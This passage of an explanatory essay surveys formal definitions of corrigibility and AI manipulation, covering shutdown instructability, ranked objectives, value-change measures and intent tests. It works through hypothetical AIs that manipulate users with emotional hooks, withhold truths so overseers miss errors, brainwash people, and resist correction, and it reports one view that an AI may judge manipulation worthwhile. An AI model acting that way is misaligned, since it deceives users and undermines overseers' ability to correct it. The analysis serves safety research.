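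Under some assumptions, a shutdown-aligned AI has to preserve the human's vigilance and obey the requests it actually receives. The result assumes that the AI is cautious, controls its own shutdown and sometimes keeps running. It also assumes that the AI is uncertain enough about what the human wants that it can't rule out that stopping is better whenever the human has asked it to stop, or may have failed to ask when they should have. The result doesn't apply to the chatbot, because the chatbot can work out exactly what the user wants from the reversed request.

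### An algorithm that needs the answer in advance

Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm in which the developers choose any reward R for the AI's task, and the AI picks the policy with the highest expected R among those that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. If any such policy exists, the chosen one is shutdown instructable by definition. Because the three conditions are constraints and not penalties, no reward is large enough to make the AI break one of them.

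Vigilance and caution are difficult to use as conditions because both refer to U, the human's true payoff. Carey and Everitt call these concepts value-laden and admit that developers who knew U could simply build an AI to maximise it, which would make human instructions much less useful. People want a corrigible AI largely because they expect to get U wrong.

Suppose the chatbot's developers wrongly believe that every conversation is worth +1 to the user. By their calculation, continuing is never worse than stopping, so every user counts as vigilant whatever they ask for, and the hook satisfies the constraint. Only obedience is unaffected by the mistake, because its formula doesn't contain U.

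Carey and Everitt suggest methods that may come close to meeting the vigilance and caution conditions without full knowledge of what people want. For vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, developers could train the AI to spell out the consequences of its plans, and tools that examine an AI's internal workings could help detect lies. For caution, they suggest penalties such as attainable utility preservation. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because vigilance has to hold with probability 1.

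They also examine whether older methods satisfy the conditions. For utility indifference and causal indifference, they have to assume that an AI with no incentive to influence the request will leave the human vigilant. That assumption covers the hard part of the problem, because an indifferent AI may still mislead people. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI learns what a human wants from the human's behaviour and then acts on it. If the AI learns this correctly, it can be shutdown aligned under some further conditions. If it starts with mistaken assumptions about the human, it may ignore instructions that would have corrected them.

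Even obedience requires a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power is enough to shut down a simple machine, but it could be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and useless if the system has passed its work to other systems. Carey and Everitt say that a system should ideally stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly.

### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi considers the need for an explicit human payoff a serious practical weakness. He instead gives an assistant five separate objectives and ranks them, so that the assistant never sacrifices safety for its task.

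He first studies a single round of a game in which the assistant and the human each see only part of the situation. The assistant sends a message and makes one of three moves: disable the off switch and act, wait for the human's approval, or turn itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it act or turns it off.

The assistant maximises the weighted sum α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The table describes the five objectives and adds invented weights.

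| Objective | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or turning itself off | 10 |
| U₂, access to the switch | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, and as low as −1 if not | 8 |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every sentence is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| U₄, low impact | 0 if a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply works, stays the same, and as low as −1 if not | 5 |
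| U₅, task reward | The value of the result, from −B to B | 1 |

Nayebi requires the weights to fall from first to last and to satisfy three further inequalities:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|, where |c| is the smallest impact penalty above zero.

The example weights satisfy all three if B is 1 and |c| is 0.5. An assistant that acts without approval loses 20 points on deference. It can gain at most 19 elsewhere (12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on its task), so it scores higher by waiting. An assistant that lies loses 12 points and can gain at most 7.

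Nayebi proves that the best policy for such an assistant always waits, leaves the switch working, says only true things and incurs no impact penalty. Among the policies that do all this, it has the highest task reward. The result doesn't depend on how rational the human is, because the higher objectives outweigh anything the assistant could gain on its task by exploiting the human's mistakes.

The human may still not benefit. In Nayebi's counterexample, the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything, so the human gets −2 even though the assistant behaves perfectly. To prove that the human's expected payoff is at least 0, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution as assumptions. His framework therefore treats vigilance as an assumption about the human, and has no objective that rewards the assistant for keeping the human vigilant.

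The theorem also measures the human's benefit by U₅, the assistant's own task reward. If the developers specify that reward wrongly, the theorem guarantees only a result that scores well on the wrong measure. The first four objectives don't depend on knowing what the human wants, but the claim that the human benefits does.

### Imperfect learning and repeated play

In practice, an assistant would have to learn the five objectives and would make mistakes. It fails if it acts without approval, turns itself off, lies or incurs an impact penalty. Nayebi shows that the probability of failure in a single round is at most C × (e + 4m), where e is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best possible score, m is the largest error in its learned version of the score, and C depends on the weights.

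With the example weights, C is 3.2. If e and m are both 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 3.2 × 0.05, or 16%. That is a fairly weak guarantee, since these errors are small compared with the range of the total score, which runs from −30 to 17. The theorem also requires a limit on the error in every possible history of the game, although Nayebi summarises his results as covering objectives learned to a given mean-squared error. A low average error isn't enough, because a single unusual message that the assistant wrongly scores as truthful can violate the limit.

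The extension to several rounds holds under much narrower conditions than its summary suggests. It uses a discount factor γ, so that a point in the next round is worth γ points now. Each safety margin in the proof must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin for low impact is always smaller than α₄, while Nayebi's inequalities make the sum more than 4.5 times α₄. This margin can therefore meet the requirement only if γ is below 0.1, or below about 0.008 with the example weights.

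An assistant with a discount factor below 0.1 cares very little about what happens after the current round, so it has little to gain from manipulating people now to avoid correction later. By comparison, the agents that Turner and colleagues tested with an off switch had a discount factor of 0.996. The theorem therefore leaves out the far-sighted assistants that worry people most. Its upper limit on the chance of failure also grows at least tenfold with each added round. Over five rounds, the limit includes a factor of more than 11,000, so the errors would have to be tiny for it to be useful.

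Nayebi does cover one long-term danger, that an assistant might create others that people can't correct. He requires every new assistant to inherit the same five objectives. But an attacker could overwrite those objectives, so he asks whether anyone could check an arbitrary assistant after an attack.

He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Given any computer program, one can build an agent that runs the program, does one forbidden thing if the program finishes, and otherwise does nothing. An algorithm that could always determine whether such an agent will violate corrigibility could also determine whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

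This result concerns a single method that works for all agents, so developers could still prove that one carefully designed agent is safe. Nayebi also shows that a check becomes practical if it covers only a limited number of steps and allows a small chance of error. Such a check would miss an agent that spent those steps winning people's trust and misused it afterwards. It would also miss any manipulation that the definition doesn't count as a violation.

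### What an assistant can do with true statements

The truthfulness objective rules out some important kinds of manipulation. An assistant can't invent an error rate, claim that a failed booking succeeded or deny that it has disabled a safety measure. It also can't use a false alarm to frighten someone into pressing the off switch.

The rule covers only sentences that describe the situation or what the assistant has observed, because Nayebi defines truth for a formal language of such statements. Much of what people say to influence each other is not a statement. A companion app that answers a goodbye with "You're leaving already?" asserts nothing false. Requests, compliments and pleas are hard to classify as true or false, and the formal language leaves them out. A developer who let an assistant speak ordinary English would need to decide how the rule applies to them.

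Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can omit crucial information, and relies on the low-impact objective to deal with the consequences. Once the first four objectives are satisfied, the assistant predicts how the human will respond to each remaining true message and picks the one it expects to lead to the highest task reward, so it chooses what to say for its effect on the human's decision.

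If the task reward is right, this can work well. In the example of the project worth +2 or −1, an assistant that values the result as the operator does would expect a value of 1 from revealing the truth and 0.5 from keeping quiet, so it would tell the operator. But suppose the developers have mistakenly scored the bad project as +1. The assistant now expects 1 if it reveals the truth, because the operator will stop the bad project, and 1.5 if it keeps quiet. If the low-impact objective doesn't distinguish between these options, the assistant says nothing, and the operator is less likely to notice and correct the scoring mistake.

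Nayebi argues that the low-impact objective blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. Whether it does depends on which measures the developers include. One measure he suggests is the highest probability that the off switch gets pressed, taken over everything that could happen around the assistant. This measure stays the same if the assistant talks someone out of pressing the switch, because that person still could press it. Turner's measure of corrigibility misses the same kind of influence because it also takes a maximum over what people could do.

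A stricter set of measures could instead make the assistant manipulate people into refusing a change. Suppose an operator must decide whether to approve replacing an old pump, and nobody can reverse the work. If approval brings an impact penalty of 0.5, the assistant loses 2.5 points under the example weights and can gain at most 2 from the task. The assistant therefore prefers the operator to refuse. It can say that three of the last five replacements ran over budget and leave out that all five pumps now work better. Nayebi's proof avoids this case by assuming that the assistant always has a true message with no impact penalty, which may not hold when the task is to change something.

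## Looking at the change in the human's values, or at the AI's aim

Non-obstruction and vigilance both take a person's goals as given, so neither distinguishes a teacher who changes a student's ambitions from an AI that makes people want whatever is easiest to supply. A designer could instead measure how much the AI changes people's values, or ask whether it was trying to change them.

### Measuring how far the values move

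Max Harms, who argued that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal, proposed a formula in 2024 that includes a measure of value change:

Corrigibility(π) = Empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Here π is the AI's policy, π₀ is a policy of doing nothing, and V is the human's values. P(V | π) is the probability distribution over the values the human might have if the AI follows π. The function sim compares P(V | π) with P(V | π₀). It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

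Harms uses "empowerment" to mean the amount by which the AI increases the human's power, compared with doing nothing, which is different from how Salge and colleagues use the word. In his sense, people have power if things go better by their own values because they acted on those values. In his example, Queen Alice rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders pizza 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. If her servants bring what she orders, the expected rating of her meal is 0.9 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 70. If somebody with random tastes ordered for her, it would be the average of the three ratings, about 13. Her power is the difference, about 57.

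If her servants ignore her orders and read her favourite from her face, they always bring pizza, but her power is 0 because her orders make no difference. Her power is also 0 if an AI makes her order pizza no matter what she likes. So this half of the formula already discourages influence that steers a decision regardless of the person's goals.

The power measure doesn't protect the goals themselves. Harms averages power over all the values a person might have, so replacing Alice's tastes wouldn't lower it. He added the similarity term to discourage such changes. The next table uses invented numbers and treats similarity as the overlap between the two distributions. With an inactive AI, a student would have an 80% chance of valuing a career in banking most and a 20% chance of valuing medicine most.

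| The AI's policy | Empowerment | Banking / medicine | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with what the student asks | 10 | 80% / 20% | 1 | 10 |
| Also discuss philosophy with the student | 11 | 60% / 40% | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| Also flatter the student into preferring medicine | 11 | 60% / 40% | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| Brainwash the student in return for resources | 50 | 5% / 95% | 0.25 | 12.5 |

The formula gives the discussion and the flattery the same score, and ranks both below just helping with what the student asks. Harms acknowledged that his measure discourages even a talk about the history of philosophy, and wrote that he knew of no better one. He also saw that an AI might brainwash people into unlearning whatever its own actions had taught them, since this would bring their values back towards the baseline.

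The last row shows another weakness. The formula multiplies its two terms, so a large enough gain in power can offset almost any change in values. Harms himself imagined a propagandist who gives resources to AI systems that brainwash their users, but he used the example to criticize someone else's proposal.

### Defending people against other manipulators

One commenter pointed out that the formula also stops an AI from protecting people. Suppose that without the AI, advertisers would reduce the student's chance of preferring banking from 80% to 10%. If the student asks for a filter and the AI provides one that keeps the chance at 80%, the overlap with the baseline is only 0.3, so the AI loses 70% of its score for doing as the student asked. Harms agreed and thought the problem was even worse, because in the extreme case the AI might manipulate the student on behalf of the advertisers it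 had kept out.

His remedy was to shorten the comparison. In this version, the AI has a tiny chance each minute, say one in 10³⁰, of freezing for that minute. The baseline is what the person would value if the AI had just frozen, which is close to what they value now. An AI could then build the filter, because a single minute without it would hardly change anybody. But a short comparison also misses slow manipulation. An AI that moves 0.1 percentage points from banking to medicine each minute has a similarity of 0.999 every time, yet it removes the whole 80% in a little over 13 hours.

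Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, objected that even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that his measure covers only what people value for its own sake. The AI may freely tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it should not tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs, which may change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he had perhaps overstated the point. Still, someone who learns that pigs are cleverer than they thought may come to care about pigs, and it is hard to say whether that is a new value or an old one applied to a new fact.

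Another commenter suggested setting a separate limit on influence for each instruction. A request to "teach me philosophy" would permit about as much change as philosophy lessons usually bring, and the AI would ask whenever it expected to cause more or less. Harms liked the idea but raised the case of the propagandist, since an AI could stay within the limit while shifting the student's values in whatever direction someone had paid for. The commenter agreed that the kind of influence would have to be typical, as well as the amount. This is closer to how people judge teachers, but it requires knowing how teaching typically changes a student.

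In 2025, Harms withdrew the formula because of a mistake in the power term. Power is a difference, so an AI can raise it by making the subtracted part worse. In Alice's palace, the subtracted part covers the cases where an order matches the tastes of the person giving it. Servants who can read her face could obey her when she misspeaks and serve the most widely hated dish when she orders what she wants. That maximises the difference, and since Alice nearly always orders what she wants, she nearly always gets the hated dish. By the same calculation, a powerful AI would score highest by ruining the world. Harms considered dropping the subtracted part, but thought the AI might then gather power for itself whenever an instruction was ambiguous. He now recommends the formula only as a cautionary tale.

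The follow-up leaves the value-change term as it was. A critic had complained that corrigibility was supposed to spare designers from understanding human values, and that a formula that protects those values brings the problem back. Harms conceded that the AI would need at least a rough model of people's values to avoid disturbing them, but he thought this was easier than giving the AI the right values in advance.

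### What a person would conclude after long reflection

The philosophy lesson fails Harms's test because the baseline is how people would be without the AI. Byrnes considers a more generous baseline, the conclusions people would reach by themselves with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Under this baseline, an AI gives counsel when it pushes somebody towards those conclusions and manipulates them when it pushes them away. If the student would have chosen medicine after thinking it through, the philosophy lesson counts as help. Unfortunately, so does the flattery, because only the student's final choice matters under this baseline, not how they reached it.

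Byrnes worries that endless reflection might have no definite result or might drive a person mad, and that some people would not reach true beliefs by reflecting. He also worries that an AI that was sure of the outcome might not let people correct it in the meantime, which would defeat the purpose. Finally, he doesn't know how to train an AI to care about something so abstract.

A commenter on his post described one attempt to make the idea computable, from an appendix to a report by the Alignment Research Center, but was not confident of having understood it. Roughly, the AI predicts the person's future self after each action it could take. All these selves can ask an honest AI about what happened in the other futures. The AI then takes an action only if the selves collectively approve of it.

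Suppose an AI could show someone an advertisement so persuasive that they would let it turn the world into paperclips. The future self who saw the advertisement would approve, but most of the other future selves would ask what it led to and object, so the AI wouldn't show it. The method also limits what an AI can gain by choosing the order in which people learn things. Suppose it could show someone a series of experiences, each of which makes them care more about either cats or dogs. The first experience has an effect of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. An ordinary AI could move the person almost a full point towards cats by showing the cat experiences first. But the future selves, averaged over all possible orders, have the same preference between cats and dogs as the person had at the start.

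The answer is less clear if the available experiences are lopsided. If one experience moves people a full point towards cats and nothing moves them towards dogs, the average depends on how much weight the designer gives to futures that include that experience. With equal weights, the person moves half a point. If the designer treats the experience as strange and unlikely, the person moves less.

To carry this out, an AI would have to predict how a person would develop after every possible action, and its designers would have to choose the weights and a rule for combining the verdicts. They would also have to exclude selves whose thinking had gone wrong, for example through some obviously unacceptable process. But to recognise such a process, they would need to know which influences are legitimate, which is what the baseline was supposed to establish.

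### Which self should score the AI

Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption that a person has one set of values and ask what an AI should then aim for. In their model, the AI's actions can change a person's cognitive state θ, and each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ. The same event can therefore get a high reward in one cognitive state and a low reward in another.

In their example of Bob, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 by his original values and 100 by the values he has once he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If leaving the original Bob alone scores 0, an AI does better by showing him conspiracy theories for three steps, which scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by the values he holds at each step. The same three steps would score −300 by his original values and 300 by his final values.

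Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose the scorer. The third column shows what each recommends for an unconverted Bob over three steps.

| Notion of a good outcome | Whose values score each step | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Ignores every earlier objection |
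| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock in the values people start with |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on any improvement beyond that |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that moment, but the AI may not alter how their values develop | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, with no thought for later steps | Leaves him alone | Makes the AI less capable, and some influence pays at once |
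| Privileged | One set of values that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to make the choice |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version of the person that the AI could bring about | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Existing systems resemble the first two rows. Recommendation services that learn from clicks score each step by what the user likes at the time. When developers train a language model on human ratings, the raters judge each answer after reading it, so one that wins them over by flattery or false authority can get a high rating.

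Carroll and colleagues show that scoring by the initial values instead is also unsafe, even though an AI apparently has nothing to gain by changing someone's values if the new ones don't count. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his values, it will keep him one, and will convert him back if he ever recovers. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry, changes his values in the process, and then keeps him there although he is miserable.

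Limiting how far ahead the AI plans doesn't reliably help either. Converting Bob benefits the AI only from the third step, so an AI that plans one or two steps ahead has no reason to do it. But a short-sighted system uses clickbait, which a far-sighted one avoids, because clickbait gets a click at once and loses the user's trust later.

The last row of the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy π qualifies if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every cognitive state θ the AI could bring about, where EU_θ is the expected total reward evaluated from state θ and π_noop is inaction. Among qualifying policies, the AI picks one where no alternative would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. The condition has almost the same form as Turner's non-obstruction, except that the goals belong to the possible selves of one person. It also has the fault Collman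 found, that a single objection is enough to forbid an action. If the student's banking self would regret the philosophy lessons, the AI can't give them, even if every other self would be grateful.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either permit influence that people would probably reject or are too cautious to be of much use. A designer can allow only changes that every self welcomes, and risk an AI that does nothing, or can decide which influences are acceptable, and risk getting it wrong. More data about people would not remove this choice, because the designer in their model already knows every reward function and how each one changes. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful about finding acceptable compromises, because people manage to help each other without a theory of this kind.

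In their model, a reward function can score what happens to Bob, but it can't directly express a wish about how his values should change. People do have such wishes, so this limitation matters for manipulation. Harms gives the example of wanting, on Monday, to be keener on exercise by Tuesday, but not trusting an AI to rearrange his brain to make that happen. An AI that looked only at which values he would like to have would miss this distrust.

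### Four ingredients of manipulation

The measures above are based on what happened to the person. The alternative is to look at what the AI was doing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four ingredients in existing definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A video service could have all four if it leads people into a very long series so that they keep watching because of the time they have already spent.

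A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. On a causal diagram, this incentive appears as a path from the system's action through the person to its reward. A system with this incentive isn't necessarily manipulative, because it may never learn to manipulate during training. A system can also manipulate people without the incentive, for example when a language model imitates manipulative writing from the internet.

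Intent separates systems that act on such an incentive from those that influence people by accident. The survey counts a behaviour as intended if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues for including intent in the legal definition for a similar reason. It interprets the Act's ban as covering techniques used purposefully, and requiring intent excludes a system that manipulates somebody by random chance.

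Covertness is the degree to which people don't know how a system is trying to change them. The survey classes influence that people know about as persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Some definitions rely almost entirely on covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. That definition fits the company chat assistants with secret sales goals that Jiang and colleagues tested. It fits less well if a companion app discloses that it is designed to lengthen sessions and then makes users feel guilty for leaving, since the objective is no longer hidden and the guilt may work just as well. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

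People's awareness of a system's influence is also hard to measure. They may be wrong about how the system works, and asking them whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear what they need to know to count as aware. For example, someone might know that a feed is personalised but not what its developers trained it to achieve.

Measuring harm raises the baseline problem again. To show that a recommendation service harmed its users, a researcher has to specify how those users would have developed without it, and Carroll and colleagues' 2023 survey lists several possible baselines: a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's service or no service at all. Users might also have become more polarised on their own, in which case a service that kept them moderate would count as interfering. Some influence that bypasses deliberation also seems beneficial. For example,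 making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't bother to opt out.

Some researchers avoid the question of harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. The survey objects that this would count a program as manipulative for ordering maths exercises so that pupils learn more. Such a program is meant to change what pupils believe, and people can knowingly ask for that.

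### When an effect is the reason for an act

A definition based on intent needs a test for intent. The survey describes one, inspired by criminal law, from its co-author Henry Ashton. Under his test, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner offer a more exact test using causal models. In outline, an agent chose an action for its effect on a variable if, with that variable fixed at the value it would have under the chosen action, some other action would have been at least as good for the agent.

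For example, suppose the chatbot in Carey and Everitt's model earns 1 point for every conversation that continues. The hook makes every user ask to continue, so it earns 1 point on average, while plain talk earns 0.5. If we hold the user's request fixed at "continue", plain talk also earns 1 point and the hook loses its advantage. The chatbot therefore used the hook for its effect on the request, which means it intended that effect.

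The second chatbot's developers compensate it for every request to stop. Suppose emotional replies also earn it 0.1 points through higher ratings, so the hook earns 1.1 and plain talk earns 1. Holding the request at "continue" changes neither figure, so the chatbot doesn't use the hook to prevent requests to stop. Holding the rating at its higher value raises plain talk to 1.1, which removes the hook's advantage, so the chatbot uses the hook to get the higher rating. Under this test, the chatbot does not intend to keep anybody from leaving, even though it sends the same messages to the same users as the first chatbot, and those who wanted to leave still stay. Because a chatbot might have both reasons at once, the full test can hold several variables fixed together to find the smallest set that removes the advantage.

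*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) keeps this idea but identifies the particular outcomes that gave the agent its reason, not only the variables. It finds two faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own definition of intending an outcome. An agent can count as intending something it cannot influence, and can fail to count as intending the outcome it acted for.

All such tests require knowing the agent's payoff and its model of the world. In the chatbot model, both are written down. In a language model they are implicit, and researchers can't yet read them off reliably. The system may not even represent the world in human concepts, so researchers might not recognise when its plans involve changing someone's mind. Carroll and colleagues' survey suggests testing behaviour instead, by changing how a person responds and seeing whether the system adapts to keep its influence. The therapy chatbot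 that Williams and colleagues trained would probably fail this test, because it encouraged harmful plans only when background notes marked the user as easy to exploit.

### The teacher who cares what the pupil believes

If manipulation depends on the AI's aim, a designer could let an AI tell people anything relevant, as long as it doesn't optimise for what they end up wanting. The information might change their minds, but the AI would not have chosen it for that purpose. Byrnes thinks this matches ordinary intuitions well. A friend who mentions that the red shoes fall apart in the rain would not count as manipulative, but an adviser who mentions it to earn a commission on the blue ones would.

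He still rejects the rule, because he thinks it would rule out good teaching. In his view, the most valuable thing a very capable AI could do is discover important truths and explain them, including truths about AI risk that people find strange or unwelcome. A good teacher notices where a pupil is confused, tries another explanation and keeps going until the pupil understands. The teacher is optimising for what the pupil ends up believing, and an AI that did not do this would produce explanations that nobody could follow. What people want depends heavily on what they believe, so an AI that teaches well also steers what they want.

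The maths program supports his objection, since it would be useless if it didn't try to change its pupils' beliefs. But the objection is strongest against a rule that covers all beliefs, and a commenter proposed a narrower one. Under that rule, the AI would try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments, but would be indifferent to the conclusion they draw. If people fully understood an argument and still rejected it out of prejudice, the AI would not try to persuade them further.

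A hypothetical scoring rule shows how this might work. An operator is deciding whether to keep an AI, with three considerations in favour and three against. The AI earns 1 point for each consideration the operator can correctly explain afterwards, whatever the operator decides, so it gains nothing from either decision. A one-sided summary earns at most 3 points and a balanced lesson can earn 6, which gives the AI a reason to teach well. This answers Byrnes for many practical choices. It works less well when understanding something means agreeing with it. Somebody who fully understands a proof accepts the theorem, so an AI that picks which proofs to teach also picks what people will believe. The rule also doesn't specify the order or emphasis of the six considerations, and somebody has to draw up the list.

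Another commenter would let an AI influence people's beliefs only on questions they have asked it, and would not let it consider what they will do as a result. If the AI is asked to help draft the rules for its successors and expects a mistake, it should say so openly in a note, with arguments a human can follow, rather than frame the discussion to get a better draft. The commenter admitted that this would make the AI's explanations somewhat worse, as Byrnes had warned.

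Neither version helps if the AI is mistaken. As a third commenter observed, a person who patiently teaches a conspiracy theory because they believe it has the same aim as a good science teacher and can't tell from the inside which of the two they are. Costello and colleagues found that a language model could raise or lower people's belief in such theories, depending on which side it argued. A rule about aims would have caught the model told to promote a false theory, but would have missed one that promoted the theory because it had the facts wrong.

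## Whether the line between counsel and manipulation can be defined at all

Steven Byrnes rejected the rule about aims because it would rule out good teaching. In the same post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he looked for what the researcher John Wentworth calls a True Name for manipulation, a definition exact enough to hold up when a very capable AI searches for ways round it. He guessed that manipulation doesn't have one because people recognise it through a false picture of the mind, which would explain why definitions of it keep failing.

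### The argument from free will

The argument starts with how people explain behaviour. Someone watching a friend drink coffee can predict that the coffee will reach the friend's mouth, though not each movement of the friend's hand. People explain this by saying that the friend wants the coffee, and they treat the wanting as uncaused. Byrnes thinks this is the everyday idea of free will, and that causes seem to take such freedom away. Someone who learns that a hormone from their empty stomach made them want food may feel a little as if the hormone is controlling them.

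Byrnes then claims that people use this picture to decide who manipulated whom. If Bob lies about what a button does and somebody presses it, people trace the press back to Bob's will. They assign blame in the same way, so they hold anyone who tricks another person into robbing a bank at least partly responsible. People also tend to call an influence counsel if they like it and manipulation if they don't. Byrnes thinks this fits the picture, because people count the motives they are happy with as their own and treat the others as intrusions.

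But even a person's deepest desires have causes in their biology and surroundings, including what other people have said to them. If we trace a decision back through its causes, we never reach a point where outside influence stops and the person's own will begins.

In the last premise, Byrnes expects a very capable AI to end up with accurate concepts and to see people as systems that respond predictably to what happens to them. A developer may have taught it early on to dislike manipulation, but that dislike would belong to a way of understanding people that the AI no longer uses for planning. He compares this to somebody who calculates lunar trajectories at NASA by day and sees the moon follow them home at night. The illusion does no harm because the calculations don't depend on it. An AI's dislike of manipulation might have just as little effect on its plans for dealing with people.

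He doesn't find human experience reassuring. Most people who learn how to change what others want use the skill, and they think of it as inspiration or leadership. An AI could likewise see all of its own influence as helpful advice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) summarises a related philosophical argument that a person in a world where every event has earlier causes is like a victim whose mind somebody has secretly reprogrammed, and that neither has free will. Anyone who thinks caused choices can be free has to explain how an ordinary upbringing differs from reprogramming. A good explanation might also supply the definition that Byrnes couldn't find.

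Byrnes doesn't claim to have proved that no definition exists. Everyday ideas about physics are partly false too, yet physicists have found exact concepts close to many of them. Temperature, for example, is well defined, although an observer who could track every particle would have no use for it. Abram Demski has suggested treating agency similarly by defining an agent as something whose results an observer can predict better than its actions. This works for the coffee drinker. But if an AI brainwashed someone into wanting paperclips and they pursued paperclips ingeniously, they would still count as an agent, because the definition doesn't depend on how they came to want them.

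### Replies to Byrnes

Max Harms argues that wanting can have a cause. In control theory, a system controls for something if it keeps pushing an error towards zero. A thermostat does this with the gap between the actual and the chosen temperature, and an engineer can explain how it works and who set it. Harms thinks concepts such as corrigibility can survive being made exact in this way. Byrnes accepts that exact concepts can overlap with confused ones. But control theory doesn't settle Byrnes's question, because it can describe somebody resetting the thermostat but can't determine whether they should have.

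Another commenter denied that people need the idea of free will to recognise manipulation. Deception, for example, can be described as one party telling another something false or incomplete, and the second acting on the resulting mistake in a way that serves the first. This description uses only beliefs and preferences, which an accurate model of people would still contain, so Byrnes's argument is weak against bans on deception. His argument is much stronger where an AI changes what a person wants, because the description takes preferences as given.

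A third reply was that the everyday picture is accurate enough, because it distinguishes influences by whose interests they serve. On this view, persuading someone for their own good is counsel, and persuading them against their interests for one's own gain is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Most people would still call this manipulation even though it benefits Tonya, and would think it better if Irving had found another way.

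Jacob Cannell, who has proposed building AI to increase people's power over their own future, doesn't dispute the premises about free will, but he denies that designers can or must keep manipulation out entirely. Such an AI might sometimes serve people's long-term potential best by manipulating them, much as parents do with children. He regards this as a trade-off that every approach to alignment has to manage. His answer gives up the ban on manipulation in the original definition of corrigibility and lets the AI decide when manipulation is worthwhile.

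Wentworth argues that a capable AI would have a use for the boundary between counsel and manipulation. He assumes that general intelligence works by splitting problems into smaller ones and handing each to another copy of the same problem-solver. If one copy is working on A and another on B, the first could make faster progress by taking over the second and having it work on A too. A mind whose parts kept doing this could never carry out a complicated plan. A mind that can carry out such plans must therefore have some method of stopping its parts from manipulating one another, and Wentworth guesses that most such minds would arrive at the same method.

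Byrnes doubts that the parts of a mind are so separate. In his example, someone has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater before going out. They think of using a very hot dryer, but remember that the sweater would shrink and look terrible. They still want to look nice while deciding how to dry it, so drying the sweater never becomes a rival goal. Wentworth answers that people often get absorbed in a subtask and forget what it was for. Byrnes agrees, but says they usually notice the failure afterwards and learn from it.

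One commenter thought that Wentworth's puzzle remains even if a mind handles one task at a time. A person who needs to buy food might tie a string round their finger as a reminder, but they wouldn't seriously consider making themselves vomit to be hungrier later and buy more. Both plans influence the person's later self, yet for some reason only the reminder is acceptable.

Wentworth admits that his argument doesn't show what the mechanism is. Even if every capable mind has such a mechanism, it might not work between an AI and people. The parts of a mind serve a common goal, which can be used to settle conflicts between them, but people need corrigibility most when the AI's goal differs from theirs.

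Demski would keep the idea of a boundary but define it by what people themselves would trust. He starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says how a person's present opinion should relate to their future one:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x

In words, if people learn that they will later give A a probability of x, they should give it that probability now. Suppose an operator is 30% confident that an AI is safe, and learns that after tomorrow's conversation with it they will be 90% confident. They should be 90% confident now if they expect the AI to give them sound evidence, but they have little reason to move from 30% if they expect it to pick whatever reassures them. Demski calls a change of mind legitimate if it follows this principle, which rules out opinions people form after getting drunk or after somebody has made them doubt their own memory. He also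 applies the principle to wants. Many people, for example, refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more.

This test doesn't require choices to be uncaused, but it can fail if people misjudge the AI. An operator who wrongly trusts a manipulative AI would defer to the opinion it is about to give them. Demski expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values, so he agrees with Byrnes that no short formula will be enough.

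### The superintelligent messiah

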